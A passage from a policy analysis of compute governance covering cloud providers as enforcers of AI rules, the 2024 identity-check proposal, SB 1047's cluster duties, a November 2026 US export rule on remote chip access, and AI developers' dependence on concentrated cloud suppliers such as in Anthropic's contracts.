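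Heim and colleagues' assumption that the chips for a large training run must sit close together has weakened. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Google DeepMind work in which distributed training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual connection capacity. If developers can train this way at full scale, they could combine smaller clusters in several places, and a provider would be less likely to notice any one of them.

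Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more capable models each year. Egan and Heim want officials to review it regularly. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower it whenever a new model matches the previous best with less compute. But a lower threshold covers more customers, including smaller ones, which would make it harder to keep the promise to burden only a handful of rich companies.

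### Trade secrets and foreign customers

AI developers guard their methods and data closely, and many would object to a cloud provider reporting on them. Heim and colleagues respond that billing and usage figures are usually enough for these checks, and that a provider could report to the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The customers would mostly be companies, and privacy law protects companies' data less strictly than personal data.

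However, usage data can reveal more than it seems to. Gargiulo and Kulp mention experiments in which other researchers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and even its internal settings. A provider could reduce this risk by recording less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's software did almost as well when they cut the sampling rate of their recordings 256-fold.

Foreign customers also worry that an American provider would report on them to the American government. Europe's top court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the customer's own government if it is an ally. They also accept that customers could move to countries with looser rules, and consider allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme. This could hurt American chipmakers, and it would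 work only while the United States and its allies lead in making the chips.

### The Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, go furthest in making cloud providers enforcers. Egan and Heim mainly wanted the government to know who was training powerful models and to be able to stop some of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to make training above an agreed compute limit practically impossible. They argue that nobody can test a new model for dangers that nobody has thought of, so stopping the training is safer than judging the result. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but officials can measure it before the model exists.

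Providers would log each customer's use under a verified identity and deny compute above the threshold to anyone unverified. A provider that failed could face fines, a ban or criminal prosecution. As a precedent for large fines, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite TD Bank, which US authorities fined $1.3 billion in 2024 for failures in its customer checks. Their know-your-customer plan includes no penalty for turning away an honest customer, so a cautious provider would refuse doubtful cases, as banks did when they withdrew from the Caribbean.

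Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose building limits into the chips, which would cover developers that own their data centres. In one version, a chip counts its operations and stops or slows down after using up its quota, until a national regulator or treaty body renews its licence. They expect the research for a software version to take less than a year, though a well-resourced operator might tamper with it. A tamper-proof version would take several years. They concede that limits on individual chips would not stop a training run divided into smaller pieces, and that DeepMind's work undermines their separate idea of capping how many chips can connect.

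Licences of this kind would also let the government cut off a developer without the cloud providers' cooperation. In March 2026 Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept serving Anthropic because they read Hegseth's boycott narrowly. If Anthropic's chips had needed a government licence, officials could have declined to renew it, and the chips would have stopped working however the providers interpreted the boycott.

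## Laws that make computing suppliers screen their customers

US lawmakers and officials have tried three times to write parts of this banking model into law. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for cloud customers, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. That August, California's legislature passed a bill imposing duties on operators of very large computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it. The third attempt, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

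### The identity-check proposal of 2024

The 2024 proposal carried out two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and disappearing before investigators could trace them. Joe Biden signed the second in October 2023 and extended the idea to AI training. Under the proposal, American cloud providers would have had to:

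- verify the identity of each foreign customer and of the people who ultimately owned it
- make foreign resellers of their services run the same checks
- certify their procedures to the Commerce Department every year
- report within 15 days any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for hacking

The commerce secretary could also have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries.

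The identity checks applied to rentals of any size, from a foreign student renting one server to a company renting 10,000 chips. Egan and Heim had wanted to check only the few customers near a very high compute threshold, which would have cost far less.

The cloud industry objected to the expense and warned that foreign customers would move to providers elsewhere that collected less information. It also argued that a serious hacker would pass the checks with a stolen identity, and that a provider that does not read its customers' files cannot tell what a model could be used for. The last objection is strong against the reporting duty, which depended on a model's possible uses.

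Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still require the identity checks. In a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the department made similar checks a condition of certain chip exports to China. The buyer must screen its own customers rigorously to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely.

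### California's shutdown requirement

SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, mainly placed safety duties on developers of very large models. One section applied to operators of computing clusters when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It required the operator to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the compute for, and to assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. It also required the operator to keep these records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request.

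The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run its models. The cluster section did not say when to use this ability and gave the customer no right to a hearing. An operator could have complied without ever shutting anyone down. A nervous operator could also have used its own contract to cut off a customer on weak evidence.

The section would have covered very few operators. The bill defined a computing cluster as having a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips using 16-bit numbers, or about half as many using 8-bit numbers. The bill did not specify which number format to use.

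California's bill would have treated American and foreign customers alike, because the duties depended on the size of the training run. Governor Gavin Newsom objected to that approach when he vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the most expensive ones and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His criticism also applies to the duties on computing clusters, which used the same threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers left out the cluster duties.

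### How the November 2026 rule works

The Commerce Department decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing and confirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia. The new rule narrows this gap by controlling the chips instead of the rental. Whether a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre now depends partly on who will use them.

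The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, sets out the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), however, BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

One example of how the steps fit together is an operator in Osaka that orders 2,000 H100s and agrees to rent half of them to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company.

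The duty to get a licence falls on whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them to a new user or use within a foreign country. This could be the chipmaker, a distributor, the firm that assembles the servers, or the data centre operator. US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. A foreign product with only a little American content is normally exempt from export controls, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this exemption does not apply here. The Chinese customer does not apply for the licence, but it cannot get the chips without one.

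**What counts as knowledge.** The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply more than the permitted amount of computing power to a covered company. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from evidence that somebody deliberately avoided finding out. The seller therefore has knowledge if the Osaka operator has told it about the tenant, and may have it if it has seen press reports about the deal and decides not to ask. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Unlike the 2024 proposal, this rule does not list identity details to collect, and relies on sellers to investigate for fear of having missed something.

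**Counting linked data centres.** The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. The tenant's 1,000 H100s exceed it, at about 15.8 million. Splitting them equally between Osaka and Tokyo would put about 7.9 million at each site, but BIS adds sites together if they are "linked". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing they sell to covered companies separate. Two unconnected operators could each rent the tenant 500 chips without reaching the limit, unless one was indirectly supplying the other's share.

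The Osaka operator would itself need a licence if it started with only Japanese customers and took on the Chinese tenant a year later. This would be true even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. In effect, the rule makes the operator keep checking its customers for as long as it owns the chips.

**What existing services must do.** A data centre that was already supplying more than the limit to covered companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it "may face future export restrictions". This puts its future chip deliveries at risk but does not require it to cut off any customer. A separate 30-day clause protects some shipments already on their way.

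Covered companies may use any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. To establish that a customer is running one, the operator may have to rely on the customer's word or inspect work that it normally leaves private, because a large recommender and a language model can use the same chips.

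BIS decides licence applications case by case. It has not announced a general policy of refusing them for these data centres, but applicants have no right to a licence.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Buyers with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files the required reports. A Malaysian data centre with only Malaysian customers therefore needs permission to buy chips that an American hyperscaler can install in the same country without it.

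The new rule can cover a data centre in Japan or France because of where its customer has its headquarters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes it as restricting chips for data centres in embargoed countries, but those restrictions already existed. The rule does not seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, since the licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers abroad. A Chinese company renting chips in Virginia may therefore fall outside this rule, although it would have faced an identity check under the 2024 proposal.

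### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's result varies with the length of the numbers, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's published speeds give these figures for the chips in widespread use:

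| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 servers of eight chips |
| GB200, in a 72-chip rack | About 40,000 | 300 | Just over four racks |
| GB300, in a 72-chip rack | About 60,000 | 200 | Just under three racks |

The GB300 scores higher than the GB200 mainly because Nvidia made it faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. A data centre that upgrades its racks can therefore cross the threshold with fewer chips, even if its capacity for 16-bit training barely changes.

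The limit is small by the standards of the leading developers. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI opened a training cluster with 100,000 H100s, about 130 times the limit. California's bill would have regulated clusters of roughly that size. The limit is also low compared with what Chinese companies have been renting. Contracts linked to Tencent covered much of a batch of 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan, according to an article republished by MEXC. At about 36,000 TPP per chip, the whole batch is 45 times the limit.

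A cluster at the limit can still train a serious model if its owner is patient. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives a peak of 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed for 90 days:

750,000 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a quarter of the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and a fortieth of the 10²⁶ in the California bill. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. These are H100s with slower connections, made for the Chinese market. At the same efficiency, 760 H100s could do that training in about five months. A limit in the hundreds of chips is therefore easier to defend than it first looks if BIS wants to stop Chinese developers renting enough to build a competitive model. It is much too low if BIS wants to catch only the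 most powerful models.

TPP measures how fast a cluster can compute, whereas the thresholds in the EU and California measure how much computing was used to train a model. An operator can calculate the TPP it rents out from an inventory and a contract, without estimating how heavily the customer used the chips or finding out whether it trained a model on them.

### A test of headquarters

BIS justifies the rule by the danger of advanced AI, warning that rented chips could help other countries develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. Yet apart from the recommender exception, the licence test does not depend on what a customer's AI can do. Under this test, a supplier would need a licence to let a Chinese hospital group train a tumour-detection model on 800 H100s, but not to let a French developer train a model with dangerous hacking abilities on ten times as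 many chips in the same building.

The 2026 rule covers more than 20 countries, including Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Sudan, but few companies from countries other than China on the list rent AI chips on this scale. A company also counts as being from a covered country if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. When an earlier rule applied the same kind of test, SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, gave the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker mostly owned by China's Geely. On that reading, Volvo would count as Chinese under the 2026 rule too.

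This resembles the ownership rule that Anthropic adopted in 2025 for Claude and has the same strengths and weaknesses. A covered company's best hope is that BIS will consider the company's conduct when a supplier applies for a licence.

The new rule's test comes from an existing licence requirement. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with an ultimate parent in the covered countries, including foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this in guidance dated 31 May. The new rule extends the same treatment to companies that use the chips remotely.

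### Moonshot, Z.AI and the data centres of South-East Asia

Before the rule, Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, had been looking for Nvidia chips in several places. In July a White House official accused it of using banned chips to build Kimi K3, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). In early November it was reportedly seeking remote access to chips in Europe, which US law did not then restrict (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). Bloomberg also obtained documents, which Moonshot disputes, about a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026). At eight chips a server and about 54,000 TPP a chip, the servers would total around 14 million TPP, slightly more than a foreign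 data centre may now supply without a licence.

The rule led Moonshot to drop at least one contract. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company abandoned a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement. At the late-2026 rental price of around $7 an hour for a B300, $150 million would pay for roughly 2,400 chips for a year, or nearly 500 for five years. Either number would put the data centre well over the limit.

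If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to Reuters' sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). That is the worst case, since a data centre may still rent Moonshot a few hundred chips or apply for a licence to rent it more.

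Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and thought the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. The model was already late for other reasons before the rule could have had much effect. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size. If so, the company has found one way to manage with less computing, at least for a while.

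The Business Times reported that Asian data centres had begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. Losing Chinese customers would lower prices, but a fall of this size over a few weeks could have other causes. If American developers take the empty capacity, the data centres will recover much of their income, and the rule will have moved computing power from Chinese companies to their rivals.

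Malaysia said it would alert its data centres to companies on US blacklists. The New York Times had reported that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Tencent contracts in Japan also went through a third party. The rule may be hard to enforce in these cases, because the data centre's owner may know only the firm that signed the contract. BIS covers "indirect" access because of such arrangements, but a data centre can discover the real user only if it asks and gets an honest answer.

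### Fair warning and enforcement

Supporters of tighter controls had complained for years that China could rent access to chips it could not buy. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer these critics. The rule closes much of the gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023, but it is not the blanket ban they opposed, because BIS allows small rentals and case-by-case licences.

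BIS published the 132-page rule on 16 November without first inviting comments and put it into force three days later, leaving businesses almost no time to prepare. Johnson explains that an agency can skip the usual consultation by issuing an "interim final" rule, a procedure often reserved for emergencies. Companies may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster expects objections to the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

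The firm also warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule. The operators of those data centres could point to the department's position from 2009 and 2014. Punishing them for deals they had reason to think were legal would be harder to justify than making them stop.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether the department can enforce the rule, why it chose those five countries and what compliance will cost. The doubts about enforcement are well founded. In 2025 the think tank CNAS reported that the department had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. An inspector visiting a data centre can count the chips, but has to examine contracts, ownership records and access logs to find out who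 uses them.

The department may not need many inspectors to deter a large operator, though. A data centre that loses its supply of Nvidia chips soon has little to offer customers who train advanced models, so it has a strong reason to turn away suspicious ones. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. This pressure will work less well on a small intermediary that has already bought its chips and can close down when officials start asking questions.

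In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access to restricted technology directly. The November rule depends on somebody exporting a chip or changing its use. If the bill became law, officials could require a licence for the rental itself, even from a data centre in the United States.

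## Whether concentrated supply gives cloud providers power over AI developers

The November 2026 rule binds every exporter of the chips it covers, so a Chinese company that one supplier refuses cannot simply go to another. A cloud provider acting alone can withhold only its own chips. Its power over an AI developer depends on how soon the developer can get chips elsewhere, and at what price.

### Shares of the cloud market and of AI chips

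AWS took 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the market analyst Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, 2%. The three leaders' combined share was 61%, one point lower than a year earlier. Google had gained three points and AWS had lost three, although AWS's sales grew by 39%.

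Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around 25% of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

The two measures differ because Synergy counts what customers spend, including on ordinary databases and websites, while Epoch counts AI chips, whoever uses them. Meta owns enough chips to make Epoch's top five but is not among the leading sellers of cloud services. Epoch AI points out that Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Anthropic owns hardly any chips but has 2% of Synergy's cloud market, presumably because Synergy counts sales of access to Claude.

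Neither measure shows how many chips a developer could rent next month. Epoch AI notes that a lot of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the top AI developers, so a large developer that lost its supplier could try to outbid them. Epoch thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less for a developer that had to switch suppliers.

### Developers that own their chips

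Google and SpaceX could keep training models even if every outside cloud provider dropped them. Google designs its own AI chips, TPUs, which supply about three-quarters of its compute and make it less dependent on Nvidia. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in 2026, trains on Nvidia chips in its own data centres. Meta also relies mostly on chips it owns, though it has signed some rental deals.

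These companies leave a large gap in any plan to govern AI through cloud contracts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, converting each type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s:

| Developer | Estimated compute in use, in H100-equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented |
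| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 996,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceX's AI business | 615,000 | Parent company |

The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million. By the central estimates, the three developers whose parent companies own data centres used just over half of the total.

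Companies that own computing capacity also rent it when they run short. According to 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, Google now rents capacity from SpaceX, as does the start-up Reflection AI. If SpaceX stopped serving Google, Google would have to slow some of its work, but it could choose which work to slow.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and their long contracts

No single supplier could replace the compute OpenAI would lose if all its others dropped it. All the chips that SpaceX's AI business was using at the end of 2025 would have replaced only about a third of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI has reduced the risk by adding suppliers. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and by that November OpenAI had also signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon.

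Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments for compute and infrastructure in its listing documents, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The table takes the terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and those for SpaceX from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

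| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, and Anthropic can leave only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can leave over a breach, or cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
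| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after January or March 2027, depending on the contract |

Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon for ten years, but Amazon has not necessarily promised to serve Anthropic regardless of Anthropic's conduct. A contract that the customer cannot cancel may still let the supplier suspend service if the customer breaches the supplier's use policy.

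SpaceX is the weak point in Anthropic's supply because it is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers and can end its contracts sooner than Google, Amazon or Microsoft. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, the contracts would end in early April and at the end of May 2027. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Sean's yearly averages for the other three add up to about $34 billion. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute may be smaller than its share of the spending, since its chips may cost more, and the averages hide growth in later years.

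Recent deals suggest that replacing a supplier could take anywhere from two months to a year, so ninety days' notice could be enough or could fall nine months short. Anthropic announced its first SpaceX contract on 6 May 2026, and SpaceX phased in the capacity during May and June. A developer can therefore gain hundreds of thousands of chips within two months if another company has a working cluster to spare. But Anthropic's commitment with Microsoft, signed in November 2025, began a year later. Building a new cluster takes, at best, somewhere between two months and a year. xAI got its first 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, which the industry considered remarkably fast.

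In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion in duplicate capacity, rebuilt software and slower service. The monthly fee Anthropic pays SpaceX is now about two and a half times what it was then. If the cost of moving grew in proportion, it would now be $7–12 billion. Anthropic could afford that, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but it could not move if no other provider had chips to rent out.

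Lost sales could cost more than moving to another provider. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $184 million a day, and many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Some would switch to competitors permanently after a long interruption. Losing one of its several suppliers would interrupt only part of Anthropic's service, which is why an analyst interviewed by Morningstar thinks it has more room for error than a smaller laboratory.

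Some evidence suggests that Anthropic can buy compute at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year ones. But SpaceX's biggest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, also paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion that quarter. If this is the same money, it shows how much SpaceX charges for flexibility but gives little evidence about who could replace SpaceX.

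### Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies

A start-up that rents from one provider looks the most exposed, but it can often move fastest. Suppose it trains on 256 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At November's price of $7.19 an hour, replacements would cost about $1.3 million a month, and several neoclouds rent chips in such quantities. Moving the half-trained model is easy. If the model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, a full saved copy takes up about a trillion bytes. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy it in about 13 minutes:

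(10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

The software can take much longer to move. Code written for Nvidia chips needs only modest changes to run on another provider's Nvidia chips, but moving it to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips can require substantial rewriting. Anthropic has software that assigns work to all three kinds of chips and to AMD's, and told investors that it took "years of significant investment to build", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Few start-ups could afford that. A start-up that built everything around TPUs would have few alternatives to Google, while one that used Nvidia chips might be running again within weeks.

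University researchers face the same technical work with less money and fewer engineers. Those who use a university-owned or publicly funded cluster don't depend on a cloud provider, though they may have to queue.

Chinese developers can rent from Alibaba and other domestic providers, but those companies also struggle to get the most advanced chips. If AWS alone dropped a Chinese developer, the developer could try a data centre in Malaysia or Japan. Under the new US rule, every large data centre may need a licence to serve it. Moonshot's estimate that it could need twice as long between major releases therefore reflects the US government's power, and no single cloud provider could impose the same delay.

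### Where a supplier can stop a customer and is willing to

Kraakman's third condition requires a gatekeeper that can and will stop misconduct, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. With the largest developers, the doubt is mostly about whether a provider would be willing to act, because it may depend on them for a large share of its business. Amazon's contract with Anthropic is worth about 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog of signed orders, by Sean's calculation. SpaceX's biggest customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter.

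Neoclouds depend on their customers even more. CoreWeave disclosed before its 2025 listing that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in September 2026 that Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for 85% of the $103 billion in contracts held by Nscale, a British neocloud. A company that has borrowed heavily to build for one or two customers would endanger itself by cutting one off.

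The problem is reversed with small customers. A hyperscaler loses almost nothing by dropping a start-up, but the start-up can probably find another host.

The condition holds best for mid-sized developers. A company that wants 10,000 linked chips for three months may bring in well under 1% of a hyperscaler's revenue, so the hyperscaler could refuse without losing much. Other providers may have no cluster of that size free for months because they have promised their capacity to bigger customers. A training run of this size could come close to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so regulators would care about some of these developers.

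A chip shortage can also make a supplier less afraid of losing a large customer. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if its contracts with Anthropic ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, since it was explaining why it did not have to publish the contracts, but the claim is plausible while chips are short. If the contracts ended during a shortage, SpaceX would lose only the income from the weeks it took to find a new customer, whereas Anthropic could spend months looking for chips. If supply caught up with demand, SpaceX would be the more dependent of the two, and a regulator that relied on SpaceX's leverage could lose it.

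New suppliers may bring that about. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. But much of the capacity that neoclouds have promised does not exist yet. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, premises or permits. For example, if the neocloud Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it lapses. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027, months after SpaceX could have left.

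Anthropic is also planning its own data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct. Partner companies will find the sites and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the chips, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years before interest. This should make Anthropic less dependent on its rivals' clouds, but it will still depend on landlords and lenders. Forlini lists Google ($20 billion) and Amazon ($15 billion) among Anthropic's potential sources of infrastructure finance, behind the chip designer Broadcom ($42 billion). Google and Amazon could therefore keep some influence over Anthropic even if it rented less from them.

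### Suppliers that invest in their customers and compete with them

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each host Anthropic, invest in it, compete with it, resell Claude and buy Claude for their own use. Most of these roles give them reasons to keep Anthropic running, but competition gives them a reason not to. That reason is strongest when chips are scarce and a supplier has to choose between a customer's training run and its own.

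SpaceX makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude, and Forlini does not name it among the suppliers that have invested in Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, SpaceX would lose a customer but also a competitor. It therefore has less reason to be patient in a dispute than Amazon, whose warning to officials about Fable 5 in June 2026 put its own large investment at risk.

AI providers have similar conflicts of interest. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to Windsurf, a start-up that makes coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save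 it for lasting partners.

Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking a rule. Windsurf's users could still connect to Claude through their own accounts, and Windsurf bought some capacity from other suppliers of the model. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored its access. The cut-off lasted only weeks, but the possibility that a competitor would buy Windsurf had been enough to cause it. A cloud provider with a clause like AWS's 30-day termination right could treat an AI developer the same way and give safety as the reason.

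In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's investment partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the deals required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. They did not find that any of the companies had broken the law.

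The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but not control, and noted that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute. Its wider investigation of cloud services, which concluded in July 2025, found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British customers' spending and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The authority blamed the low switching rate partly on technical barriers and the fees that providers charge for moving data out.

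Those fees matter more to a company with years of business records in the cloud than to an AI developer with a few terabytes to move. The low switching rate is also weak evidence about how customers would cope with a cut-off, because it describes customers who were free to stay. It does suggest that most customers have never practised a move.

In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Another EU law, the Data Act, gives customers a right to switch cloud providers and bans switching charges from January 2027. Both laws could make it easier to leave a supplier, but neither creates spare chips for a developer whose supplier has dropped it.

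### The geography of compute and Europe's fear of a switch-off

Most large AI clusters are in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, found that the country had about 75% of the computing power in the clusters they tracked, and China about 15%. They tracked only a fraction of the world's clusters, so the exact shares are uncertain. American influence also extends beyond clusters in the United States, because American companies own many of the data centres elsewhere. Synergy estimated in 2025 that European providers had only about 15% of the European cloud market.

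A European customer can keep its data in Frankfurt and still depend on a company that has to obey the US government. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

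European sanctions can also lead a provider to cut off customers outside Europe. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU put Nayara on its sanctions list. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Nayara had broken no Indian law, so it had little reason to expect that an EU decision would shut its staff out of their email.

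Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise has some value because it is public, but a court case takes time, and Microsoft might have to obey the order until it won. Anthropic obeyed the order on Fable 5 within hours, and its European customers lost the model too.

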